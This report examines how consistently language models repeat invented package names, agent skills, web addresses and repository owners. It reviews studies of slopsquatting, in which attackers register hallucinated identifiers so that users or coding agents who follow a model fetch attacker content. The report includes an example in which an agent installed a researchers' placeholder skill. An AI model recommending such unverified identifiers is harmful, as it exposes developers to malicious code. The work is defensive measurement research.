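# How reproducible language models' fabrications are, and why that matters to attackers

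## What it means for a fabrication to be reproducible

A fabrication is a specific name, address, citation or fact that a language model states and that does not exist or is false, such as a software package that nobody has published, a web address that leads nowhere, a court case with no record, or a wrong date of birth. It is reproducible to the extent that it comes back when somebody asks again, perhaps on another day, in other words, or with another model. Some fabrications recur almost every time and others never do, so anyone who counts model errors has to know which kind they are counting. The difference matters more when a person or a program will act on an invented name, because an outsider may be able to create something under that name.

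One harmless case has been public for years. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offered a command-line tool called huggingface-cli, which Python programmers got by installing a package named huggingface_hub. In March 2024, the security researcher Bar Lanyado described, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, models that recommended a package called "huggingface-cli", which did not exist at the time. Lanyado claimed the name with an empty package to see whether anyone would follow the advice, and developers downloaded it. A news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database describes the invention as recurring.

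### How a model comes to name something that does not exist

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software around it draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure. The probability of a whole answer *s* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, write out in logarithms:

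$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $s_i$ is the *i*-th token and $s_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. The model draws each token at random, and a number called the random seed determines the result. A setting called temperature makes the less likely tokens more or less probable.

The product explains a good deal about repetition. Take an invented name of four tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.95 once the previous ones are in place, the full name comes out in about 81 runs of 100. If each has a probability of 0.5, it comes out in about 6. (These probabilities are made up for the arithmetic.)

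A language model predicts likely tokens without checking them against a list of things that exist. As Andrew Nesbitt explains in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), this means that the package names it produces are sometimes real and sometimes not. The model can still be right very often, because its training text mentions popular packages thousands of times. It is more likely to be wrong about facts that follow no pattern and seldom appear in that text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts spelling, which is regular enough that large models rarely get it wrong, with birthdays, which can't be predicted from patterns.

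The research paper behind that post, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turns the intuition into a proof. Suppose the training text contains no errors at all. Build a test in which half the statements come from valid text and half are plausible errors, and use the trained model as the judge: it passes a statement if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. The share of the test that this judge gets wrong puts a floor under the share of errors the model produces when it writes freely:

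$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \cdot (\text{misclassification rate}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is usually small after the first stage of training. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the correction is small. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

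Later training partly teaches models to admit ignorance. But most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. The two models had almost the same share of right answers.

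The theory gives a lower bound on the total probability of errors, but not how that probability is divided among wrong answers. The division determines whether a particular error is reproducible. If the probability is spread over hundreds of wrong answers, the model is unreliable but no particular error is likely to recur. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (the correct date is in autumn). If most of the probability is instead on a single wrong answer, the model gives that answer repeatedly.

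Package names often behave in the second way. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2024) concludes from experiments that even a model that always chose the most probable token would produce fictitious packages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) suggests that this happens because tutorials and documentation refer to a package by an informal name or by the name of one of its parts, and every model trained on those pages learns the same wrong name. Churilov has not tested this explanation, but it fits huggingface-cli well. That string was a real command, so it must have appeared in many instructions, and a person could also assume that the package had the same name as the command.

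### Two meanings of "confabulation"

The literature has no settled term for these fabrications. "Hallucination" is the most common and covers nearly every kind of error. "Confabulation" has two meanings, which differ on whether the fabrication is reproducible.

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly names KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names KRAS G12D. The blog post that accompanies the paper, OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), describes a practical test, which is to ask again with a different seed and see whether the answer changes. Farquhar and colleagues exclude errors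 that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. Their detector targets arbitrary errors by scoring how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. As Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The narrow sense is still in use, for instance in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*.

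The wider sense covers any confident invention, stable or not. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of invented packages, gives "hallucinations" and "confabulations" as synonyms.

If "confabulation" covers only arbitrary errors, a model that recommends huggingface-cli every time is making some other kind of mistake. There is an argument for this narrow sense, since an arbitrary guess and a learned misconception have different causes and probably need different remedies. But it rules out repeated confabulations by definition, when whether they repeat is what we want to measure. It also forces a two-way split on errors when many lie in between. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each of them ten more times. The same name returned in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. For the other 18%,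 it returned in some runs but not others, and it is hard to say how often an error must repeat before it stops being arbitrary. From here on, this report uses "confabulation" in the wider sense, to mean the same as "fabrication".

### What can change between one answer and the next

A claim that a fabrication is reproducible is incomplete until it names what changed between the answers. It helps to have a word for what a user actually faces, which is never a bare model. A configuration is one model together with its settings, its system prompt (the standing instructions that an application puts in front of every conversation), its tools and the surrounding application. At least eight things can vary:

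- the run, where somebody sends the same prompt to the same configuration again and only the random draws differ;
- the sampling settings, temperature above all;
- the wording, since two people who want the same tool will seldom type the same sentence;
- the tools, because a model that can search the web or query a package list may see the real entry before it answers;
- the user, whose location, saved preferences or earlier conversations an application may add to the prompt unseen;
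- the task, when a name invented for one programming job turns up in the answer to a neighbouring one;
- the model, when the question goes to a different provider or to a smaller model from the same one;
- the version, when a provider replaces the model behind an unchanged name.

The last of these can happen without anyone noticing. Churilov requested "deepseek-chat" from DeepSeek's service, a label that nominally meant version V3.2, but in the same period the service returned an identifier for a V4 model.

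Stability under one of these changes is weak evidence of stability under another. The 43% above measures only repetition across runs. When Spracklen and colleagues compared models, 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one model, so the names that one model repeats very likely include many that no other model produces. A name can also recur across models but not across runs. Churilov found 104 names that all five tested models invented, but gave each prompt to each model only once, so the data don't show whether those names would recur if the same prompt were run again.

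Reproducibility also depends on what counts as the same fabrication. Two prose statements are the same if they mean the same thing. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are one answer to a question about the capital of France. An identifier is a string that software or a person uses to fetch something, such as a package name, a domain or a repository address. Two identifiers must match exactly to count as the same, because changing one letter will usually fetch something else or nothing.

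Published figures often blur a related distinction, between how often a model fabricates and how often it repeats a particular fabrication. Krishna and colleagues define their hallucination rate as the share of prompts that lead to at least one invented package, and they illustrate it with a model that invents a package in 43 of 100 answers to one request. That model has a rate of 43% whether it gave one invented name 43 times or 43 names once each. The repeat rate is the share of repeated runs in which a given fabrication appears again. It is about 43% for the name in the first case and about 1% for each name in the second, a difference that matters greatly to an attacker.

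### Names that anybody can claim

Programmers fetch much of their code as packages from a registry, a public service where people publish items under names. By July 2026, publishers had taken about 857,000 names on PyPI, the registry for Python, and 4.2 million on npm, the registry for JavaScript. Names go to whoever claims them first. Churilov notes that an email address is enough to register and that neither registry reviews a first upload. When a programmer types an install command with a package's name, the installer fetches whatever is published under that exact name, and the installation can run code the publisher chose. Slopsquatting is registering an identifier that models invent, so that people or automated agents who follow the model reach the registrant's content. Lanyado described the technique in 2023. Nesbitt recounts that Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation proposed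 the term in April 2025, in a conversation about what someone could learn from registry logs of failed requests about which names were worth taking. Larson based it on "typosquatting", which is registering a misspelling of a popular name to catch people who mistype it.

Some invented identifiers are not registrable, meaning that the rules of the registry or domain system don't let an outsider claim them. Go has no central package registry, and Lanyado found that many invented Go packages pointed to domains or user accounts that already had owners. Microsoft's .NET registry reserves prefixes such as "Microsoft" and "Google", and on npm an organisation can own a family of names. *PEP 752* (Lev and Potiuk, 2024), a draft proposal, would let organisations reserve prefixes for Python packages too.

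The rules against hoarding names are a weaker barrier. npm's *Dispute Resolution* policy forbids publishing a package merely to reserve its name and treats a package with no genuine function as squatted, but npm does not search for such packages. A proposed wording for PyPI's policy, in the forum thread *PyPI as a Project repository vs. Name registry*, would also usually treat an empty package as squatting. Such rules can get in the way of defenders who might want to block an invented name with a harmless placeholder, while an attacker can avoid the test by giving a package some function.

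A slopsquatter and a victim have no contact with each other, so the attack depends on a model giving the victim the same invented name that it gave the attacker weeks earlier. The attacker can usually query the same model as the victim. As Krishna and colleagues point out, training is so expensive that few people have their own model, and the one a developer relies on is normally open to everyone. The attacker's success therefore depends largely on how often the model repeats the name. If 10,000 people ask a question and an invented name has a repeat rate of 80% across the ways they ask it, about 8,000 of them will see the name. At a rate of one in 10,000, about one person will see it, and that person may well not install anything. Registering a name may be worth a great deal to an attacker if the model invents it daily for many users, but it is worth next to nothing if the model invents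 it only once.

A low overall rate of fabrication therefore doesn't establish that attackers have little to exploit. Churilov found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were fabricated across five models from 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest rate, still made 1,098 such mentions, spread over 605 names, an average of fewer than two per name. Some of these names could be valuable to an attacker if the model would repeat them often, but a single pass through the prompts can't show how often each would recur.

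An auditor testing a model samples from the same distribution of outputs as attackers and users do. In ten runs of a prompt, a fabrication with a repeat rate of 50% has a 99.9% chance of appearing at least once, while one with a repeat rate of 1% has less than a 10% chance. The fabrications that repeat often, which are the ones useful to an attacker, are therefore also the easiest to find by testing. They are also the easiest to prove, because an auditor can give the developer the prompt and the fabricated name, let the developer see the error occur, and rerun the prompt after the fix. If a fabrication appeared once and never returned, the only evidence is the log of that conversation.

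## Establishing that a name is really invented

A researcher has to show that a name is invented before measuring how often it comes back. Validation means checking whether an identifier existed when the model produced it, and mistakes in this check can change a study's results considerably. Churilov published three versions of the study of five 2026 models, then a fourth in November 2026 that reported a fabrication rate about a fifth lower for every model. The models' answers were the same as before, and most of the drop came from better validation.

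Those answers date from April 2026. Churilov used 39,969 programming prompts that Spracklen and colleagues had released. About half were questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest. Churilov sent each prompt once to each of five models: DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five answers are missing from the stored data, which leaves 199,840.

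### Finding the names in an answer

Churilov's program looks for package names in install commands, such as "pip install" for Python, and in import statements, the lines of code that load an installed package. It reads only the first name after "pip install" and ignores several other ways of installing software, so the true number of invented names may be higher.

A program like this also picks up text that isn't a package name, such as fragments of file paths. In *Slopsquatting*, the software developer Schipper (2026) describes a script that searched a month of coding-agent transcripts for install commands and returned the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries". All three happen to be registered names, so a registry lookup counted them as real packages. In Churilov's case, the noise was mostly mistaken for invented names instead. The earlier versions had 3,445 distinct names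 that looked invented, and 696 of them were noise. Another 231 broke the registries' naming rules, for instance by containing a space. Nobody can publish a package under such a name, so an attacker can't use it.

Standard-library modules can cause a larger error. Python comes with modules such as os, math and json, which need no installation and so have no entry on PyPI. A check against PyPI alone therefore counts them as invented. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) measured this error in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. They asked eight small models to recommend packages and compared the names with a copy of the registry from 4 March 2026, with and without the standard library added. Leaving it out raised the Python rate under ordinary settings from 24.7% to 32.3%. The error varied between the defences they were testing, reaching 9.4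 percentage points for one. It also reversed the order of two defences, although the gaps between those two were smaller than the variation between runs. Djire and colleagues believe that earlier studies made this mistake, but Churilov's did not, since none of the 3,445 names was a standard-library module.

A Python package and the module inside it can have different names, which misled Churilov. For example, programmers install the image library Pillow but write "import PIL". A model that writes the same line is correct, but if no package has the imported name, a registry lookup makes the name look invented. Version 4 therefore drops 54 names that appeared only in import statements and that a public table links to real packages. It keeps any name that also appeared in an install command, because the installer would fetch whatever somebody had published under that name.

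### Checking the registry and dating the check

That left 2,464 names to look up. The earlier versions had compared them with lists of packages from 2025, so anything published between then and April 2026 counted as invented. Version 4 instead checks the live registries, using two methods for each registry in two rounds, on 7 and 8 November 2026. A name counts as absent only if both methods fail to find it in both rounds. If the methods disagree or a server returns an error, the name is marked "unknown" and excluded, so that a network failure isn't counted as an invention. No server errors occurred, but 21 names were still marked unknown for other reasons, such as malicious packages that PyPI had removed and whose creation dates are lost. Churilov fixed the plan before the first lookup, but in a private repository, so readers cannot verify its date.

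The models answered in April, but the names were looked up in November, and an invented name could have been registered in between. Churilov therefore compared each package's creation date with the time of the answer, and counted the name as invented if the package was newer. This was true of 25 names, about 1% of the 2,282 that turned out to be invented. Without dates they would all count as real, and a study of slopsquatting would miss the inventions that somebody has actually claimed. In the same way, anyone who looked up huggingface-cli after Lanyado registered it would have found a package and might have concluded that the models were right.

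Churilov dates a PyPI package by the earliest file still on the registry, so the date is too late if the publisher has deleted older files.

Even a well-dated check shows only that a package existed, and the model may have meant a different one. If a model tells a user to install "tabula" to extract tables from PDF files, the user gets an unrelated tool for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012, because the PDF tool is called tabula-py. The researchers Akash Raj and Sargam Sahu give this example and three similar ones, and Schipper confirmed that all four names exist on PyPI. Schipper also reports that half of the inventions their detector flagged were already registered there. These aren't strictly fabrications, since the packages exist, but an existence check would put an invented name in the same group if an attacker had registered it before the test began.

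Here is how the corrections affected Claude Haiku 4.5, counting every mention of a name and not just distinct names:

| Step | Mentions |
|---|---:|
| Counted as invented in earlier versions | 1,394 |
| Correct import names of real packages | −189 |
| Packages that already existed when the model answered | −51 |
| Names that no registry would accept | −44 |
| Unknown | −11 |
| Spelling variant of an existing package | −1 |
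| Counted as invented in version 4 | 1,098 |

The correction lowered Haiku's fabrication rate from 4.62% to 3.63% of all the packages it mentioned. Import names account for almost two-thirds of that correction, and they are the largest part of the correction for the other four models too.

### Why correct names look like repeated inventions

Validation errors distort a study of repetition more than a study of error rates. Different models often invent different names, but those that have learned the correct import name all produce it. A correct name misclassified as invented therefore looks like an unusually repeatable fabrication.

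In Churilov's data, the 54 import names were only 1.6% of the names that had looked invented, but the five models mentioned them 906 times, or about 17 times each. Names confirmed as invented averaged fewer than three mentions. Nearly half of the import names (26 of 54) came from all five models, compared with 5% of the Python names that were really invented (88 of 1,746). Import names would also distort an experiment that ran one prompt many times, because a correct import name would probably appear in almost every run and be mistaken for an invention with a repeat rate near 100%.

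The correction therefore reduced the set of names that all five models invent from a reported 127 to 104. (The stored data gave 139 names under the old method, and Churilov could not reproduce the 127.) Even 104 may be slightly too high, because it includes four npm names, such as @ember/service, that belong to Ember, a web application framework. As Schipper points out, code that imports them is correct because Ember's main package supplies them, but Churilov's exemption for import names covers only Python. An attacker could not use these four names anyway, since only the organisation behind Ember can publish under @ember.

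The old figures are still easy to find. The Taiwanese news article *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026), Schipper's post, and the abstract of a talk at a 2026 event of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) all report 127 names that all five models invent, 53 of which attackers could still register. These figures were current when the three sources appeared, but version 4 has since replaced both.

There is no new figure to replace the 53, which combines two counts reported after Churilov disclosed the earlier list in April 2026. PyPI's security team reported that outsiders could register 41 of the Python names, without saying which, and the security company Socket identified 12 such names on npm. All 12 are still in the corrected set, but the Python part has changed, so it isn't publicly known how many of the 41 remain.

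### Rates per mention and per generation

After these corrections, between 3.63% and 5.02% of package mentions are fabricated, depending on the model. A second rate is the share of generations (single answers to single prompts) that contain at least one invented package. The two rates rank the models differently. The last column below can be calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Invented, % of mentions | Generations with an invention, % | Refusals, % | Non-refused generations with an invention, % |
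|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 1.27 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 18.77 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 8.11 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 1.97 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 31.51 | 3.1 |

Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention and the lowest per generation, mainly because it refused 31.51% of the prompts (counting empty replies and replies of "none" as refusals). A refusal mentions no packages, so it doesn't affect the per-mention rate, but it lowers the per-generation rate because it counts as a generation without an invention. Without refusals, GPT-5.4-mini has the third-lowest per-generation rate. Models also differ in how many packages they name per answer, and naming more gives a model more chances to invent one.

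The rate per mention is more useful for deciding whether to trust a package that a model has just named. The rate per generation shows how often users will encounter an invented name, but it falls when a model doesn't answer. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, so the model might refuse less often in normal use. The prompts it did answer may also not be typical of the whole set.

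Both rates depend on the mix of prompts. Across the five models, 2.28% and 3.10% of mentions were fabricated on the two sets of Stack Overflow questions, and 4.79% and 5.44% on the two sets written by a language model.

Long answers can also dominate a rate per mention. Djire and colleagues report two rates for each model, one pooled across all mentions and one calculated for each prompt and then averaged. For a small Qwen model recommending packages for the programming language Rust, the pooled rate was 63.1% and the average was 39.8%. The pooled rate gives more weight to prompts that produced long lists, and those lists tended to contain a higher share of invented names.

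### Skills, where no complete list exists

PyPI and npm each keep a complete list of their packages, but no complete list exists for skills, which are downloadable bundles of instructions that teach an AI agent a task. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent 15,000 prompts to 12 configurations and used two searches to check the skill names that came back. The first search covered an index built from several registries and collections, one of which lists more than 1.7 million skills. If a name wasn't there, the second search looked for a skill file with that name on the code-hosting site GitHub. A name counted as invented only if neither search found it. Names were converted to lower case with hyphens before they were compared, so that a difference in formatting would not cause a real skill to be counted as invented.

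This method errs towards counting names as real. A name counts as real if one matching file exists anywhere on GitHub, whoever wrote it. Yuan and colleagues also don't describe comparing the file's date with the time of the answer, so an invented name would count as real if someone published a skill with that name between the answer and the check.

Yuan and colleagues found that between 6.5% and 62.0% of names were invented. This is higher than Churilov's 5%, but they count each distinct name once, however often it appears, which can raise the figure. If a model recommends one real package 90 times and ten invented ones once each, 10% of its mentions are invented, but 91% of its distinct names are. Yuan and colleagues also compare their range with the 5.2% to 21.7% that Spracklen and colleagues found for packages, and attribute the gap to how little models know about skills. That is probably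 part of the explanation, but the package figures are rates per mention, so the different counting methods may also explain some of the gap.

Yuan and colleagues define their rate as excluding extraction noise, but the published rates include noise among the distinct names in the denominator. This makes little difference for most configurations. For the agent OpenCode running the model Ministral-3 8B, though, 560 of the 4,830 names were noise, and excluding them would raise the rate from 62.0% to 70.1%.

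Refusals also affect this rate differently, because an empty answer adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator. It can lower the rate only if the model stays silent on prompts where it would otherwise have invented a skill. Yuan and colleagues say that GPT-5.4-mini got its low rate of 6.5% mainly by naming no skill for 52.5% of prompts, but the same model inside another agent, OpenClaw, named no skill for 56.1% of prompts and still had a rate of 25.5%.

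### Invented web addresses and who could claim them

Outsiders can usually claim invented skill names, just as they can package names, and creating a public GitHub repository can be enough. Yuan and colleagues claimed one invented name, classification-model-builder, with a harmless placeholder. When they told the agent Claude Code to install the skill it had recommended, it found and installed the placeholder.

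Web addresses are more complicated because they have several parts. In docs.example.com/start, the registered domain is example.com, "docs" is a subdomain and "/start" is a path. A model can invent any of the three. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, asked two models for addresses connected with 913 well-known brands and collected 2.1 million distinct ones. It classed 809,455 of them, or 37%, as dead, and divided these by the part that the model had invented:

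| Invented part | Share of dead addresses | Who could make the address work |
|---|---:|---|
| Path | 49.7% | Normally only the owner of the website |
| Subdomain | 39.5% | Normally only the owner of the domain |
| Whole domain | 10.8% | Anyone who registers the domain |

The main exceptions are sites where anyone can create pages. On a code-hosting site, for instance, a path may name a repository, and the French-language news report *HalluSquatting* describes how attackers could register repository names that models invent.

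These figures imply that outsiders could claim only about a tenth of the dead addresses, but Unit 42's count of unregistered domains implies at least 31%. It reports about 250,000 such domains among the dead addresses, while the whole-domain group contains only about 87,630 addresses. If the figure of 250,000 is right, many addresses in the other groups must also have had unregistered domains, even though Unit 42 describes those groups as inventions on existing domains. One of its own examples is a subdomain "admin" on a domain that nobody had registered at the time.

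The figure for paths is also hard to interpret. Unit 42 describes testing addresses with a DNS lookup, which finds the server for a domain or subdomain but can't show whether a particular page exists on it. A missing page may also have existed once, in which case the model may be correctly repeating an address it learned from an old document. Checking this would require an archive of old web pages.

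Separating invented domains from other dead addresses can still change which model looks riskier. Of Unit 42's two unnamed models, the first produced dead addresses 44.6% of the time and the second 27.5%. But a fifth of the second model's dead addresses were whole invented domains, or about 5.5% of everything it produced, compared with roughly 3% for the first. The second model therefore gave attackers more domains to register, even though it produced fewer dead addresses.

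## Repeating the same prompt

The simplest test of whether a fabrication is reproducible is to send the same prompt to the same configuration again and see whether the same name comes back. Researchers have published at least four such tests since 2024, two for packages, one for skills and one for the addresses of code repositories. Their headline figures range from about 14% to 78%. The models differ, but much of this spread probably comes from how each team chose the name it counted.

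### 500 package prompts, ten times each

Spracklen and colleagues, whose study is the usual reference point, tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024, including three GPT models and open ones such as CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder. They prepared about 19,200 prompts for each programming language. Half came from Stack Overflow. For the other half, they had a language model turn descriptions of heavily downloaded packages into requests for code that does the same job. All 16 models wrote Python and 14 also wrote JavaScript, which makes 30 tests and 576,000 code samples.

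Only 7% of the output contained an install command, so the researchers also asked the model which packages each code sample needed and which would help with the original problem. They compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 440,445 (19.7%) were invented, with 205,474 distinct names among them. The low average of about two mentions per name isn't evidence against repetition, because each model wrote code for each prompt only once.

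Spracklen and colleagues randomly chose 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times. They limited the test to Python and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B). The original invented name reappeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%.

They also report that 58% of the names returned more than once. If 39% never returned, then 61% returned at least once, including roughly 3% that returned exactly once. People commonly misread the 58% as the share that returned at least once, and the paper's later wording, that 58% "are repeated within 10 iterations", adds to the confusion. *Package Hallucinations*, a shorter account of the same work by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), gives rounder figures that are consistent with this, with about 45% returning every time and about 60% at least once.

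### What ten runs can show

Suppose a name has a fixed repeat rate *p* and the runs are independent. The chance that it returns exactly *k* times in *n* runs is then

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

For ten runs, this gives the following (rounded) chances:

| True repeat rate | Returns in no run | Returns in some runs | Returns in all ten |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
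| 10% | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| 30% | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | 0% | 65% | 35% |
| 99% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

A name that never returned in ten runs may still be fairly common. Solving $(1-p)^{10} = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 0.26$, so a name with a 26% chance of appearing in each run has about a 5% chance of being missed ten times in a row. When a ten-run test classes a name as unrepeated, we can therefore conclude only that its rate is below about 26%, at 95% confidence. A name with a rate of 20% would reach about 2,000 of every 10,000 people who sent the prompt. With 100 runs and no returns, the bound falls to about 3%.

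Ten repeats also leave the true rate uncertain when a fabrication does return. Ten returns out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, and five out of ten with any rate from 19% to 81%.

"At least once" is an especially weak criterion. A name with a 30% rate has a 97% chance of returning at least once in ten runs, so the 61% includes such names along with ones that appear in every answer. The result also depends on the number of runs. A name with a 10% rate has a 65% chance of returning at least once in ten runs and is almost certain to return in 100. "At least once" figures from studies with different numbers of runs therefore can't be compared.

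Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a single name recurs, but we can infer a good deal about the group from 500 names. If the persistent names typically had a 90% chance of appearing in each run, about two-thirds of them would miss at least one of ten runs. Spracklen and colleagues found far fewer misses than that: 43% of names returned every time, and only about 15% returned between two and nine times. If all the names that returned at least twice shared a single rate, it would have to be about 97% to match those results.

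If a name never returned in ten repeats, that can't rule out a 26% chance of it returning on each repeat, but few of the names that never returned can have had a chance anywhere near that high. A name with a 10% chance is slightly more likely to return exactly once than not at all, yet 39% of names never returned and only about 3% returned once, which fits a chance of a little under 1%. Most names came back either almost always or almost never, and Spracklen and colleagues report peaks at zero and ten returns for each of the four models.

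The experiment's settings may have exaggerated this split. For the open models, at least, Spracklen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 when the model wrote code but 0.01 when it listed packages. At 0.01, a model picks its most probable token nearly every time. They report these settings for the main test but don't say whether the repeat test used them. If it did, a name that came from asking directly for useful packages would almost always have reappeared, while a name that depended on the generated code could have disappeared when the model wrote different code. The 43% might then be higher than a developer would see at ordinary settings.

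The formula also assumes that the rate stays the same. That is reasonable for ten runs in one afternoon, but less so if a developer sends the prompt a month later, when the provider may have changed the model.

### Twenty package questions, a hundred times each

Lanyado published a smaller test on packages in March 2024. He randomly chose 20 questions that had already produced an invented package and asked each one 100 times on each of four models, to see whether the same package would come back. The reported "repetitiveness" was 13.6% for GPT-3.5, 14% for Gemini Pro, 19.6% for GPT-4 and 24.2% for Cohere's model Coral.

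Lanyado doesn't define "repetitiveness", but it is probably the share of each model's 2,000 answers that contained the original name, which is an average repeat rate. It can't be the share of questions whose invented name was repeated, because with 20 questions every such share would be a multiple of 5%, and the reported figures aren't all multiples of 5%.

On that reading, the comparable average for Spracklen and colleagues is between 46% and 57%. Names that returned every time contribute 43 points, and those that returned between two and nine times contribute between 3 and 13.5, depending on how often they returned. The average is at least twice as high as most of Lanyado's figures, even though both tests followed a name that had already appeared.

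Several differences could explain the gap. Lanyado put the same questions to all four models but doesn't say whether each model had previously failed all of them, so some models may have been asked questions that only another model had failed. The questions also covered five programming languages, and the software Lanyado used instructed the models to say when they didn't know an answer.

Chance could also explain much of the difference. If most invented names recur either every time or never, asking a question 100 times reveals little more than asking it ten times, and the precision of the average depends on the number of questions. With 20 questions and an average near 20%, the margin of error would be roughly 18 percentage points either way. The margin for Spracklen and colleagues' 43% is about four points, because they used 500 prompts. Adding prompts usually improves an estimate of how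 repeatable a model's inventions are in general more than rerunning the same ones.

Extra runs matter when a tester is interested in a particular name. To have a 95% chance of seeing the name at least once, the tester needs 9 runs if it appears in 30% of runs, 29 if it appears in 10%, and 299 if it appears in 1%. Estimating a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 runs.

### Skills and the dominant name

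In 2026, Yuan and colleagues tested more recent models on names of skills. They drew 5,000 of their 15,000 prompts from developers' questions on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Hacker News. They built the other 10,000 from the descriptions of popular published skills, so that a correct answer always existed. They tested four models on their own and eight coding agents. Most of these models were trained before Anthropic published the standard for skills in December 2025, so all but one of the 12 configurations could search the web. The instructions told the models to return an empty list if unsure.

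For the repetition test, Yuan and colleagues chose 500 of these prompts at random and sent each one ten times to each of seven configurations. Of the resulting 3,500 prompt-configuration pairs, 1,728 produced at least one invented skill. For each of those pairs, they counted the runs that included the dominant name, which is the invented name the configuration gave most often for that prompt.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common name in an average of 7.8 of the ten runs, and in all ten runs for 53% of the cases. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, gave theirs in only 1.5 to 2.0 runs on average. Yuan and colleagues conclude that an attacker could predict Sonnet's later answers after seeing just one, but that the open-weight models' answers vary more.

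The low scores are harder to interpret. The lowest possible score is one in ten, not zero, because a pair with no invented name has no dominant name to count. Choosing the dominant name after the runs also raises the score. If a model picked at random among ten equally likely invented names, each name would have a repeat rate of 10%, but the most frequent name in ten runs would appear 2.7 times on average. A score of 1.5 to 2.0 is therefore no evidence that any single name is predictable. A tester can avoid this bias by choosing the dominant name from half of the runs and counting it in the other half. The bias matters little for Sonnet, since luck can't produce an average of 7.8.

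Runs in which a model names no skill lower its score. In the main test, the four open-weight models named no skill for 69% to 82% of prompts. If a model named a skill in only a quarter of its runs, but always the same invented one, its dominant name would appear in about 2.6 runs out of ten. The published score can't distinguish such a model from one that gives a different name in every run. Dividing the dominant name's count by the number of runs in which the model named a skill would separate the two.

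A fabricated name may appear rarely because the model seldom answers or because its answers vary. Users might not notice the difference, since few of them would see the name in either case. But the difference matters for predicting what would happen if a developer changed the instructions to make the model answer more often. A model that seldom answered but gave consistent names when it did would become much more predictable, while a model with inconsistent answers would not.

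### Repository addresses, a hundred times each

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports enough runs of the same prompt to show how a model's answers are distributed. It studies requests to clone a repository, which means downloading a copy of a project's code. A repository's GitHub address contains its name and the name of the account that owns it. People tend to remember the project and forget the owner, so they often give a coding assistant only the project's name, and the model has to supply the owner's.

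The test used ten repositories created in 2025 that were popular on GitHub at the time, and five well-known ones from 2013 to 2018 as controls. Spira and colleagues asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the command to clone each repository, 100 times per repository and model. The models had no tools, so they couldn't look anything up. When an answer contained several addresses, only the first counted.

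The models gave the wrong address 0.9% of the time for the old repositories and 92.4% of the time for the recent ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent repository, the model never gave the right owner.

Those 53 pairs all have a 100% error rate, but they vary widely in how often the same error repeats. The most frequent address made up between 7% and 100% of a pair's answers. For a repository called DeepTutor, GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong address in 98 of 100 answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's most frequent answer appeared only 9 times. Across all 60 pairs, the number of distinct addresses per pair ranged from 1 to 91 and averaged about 30.

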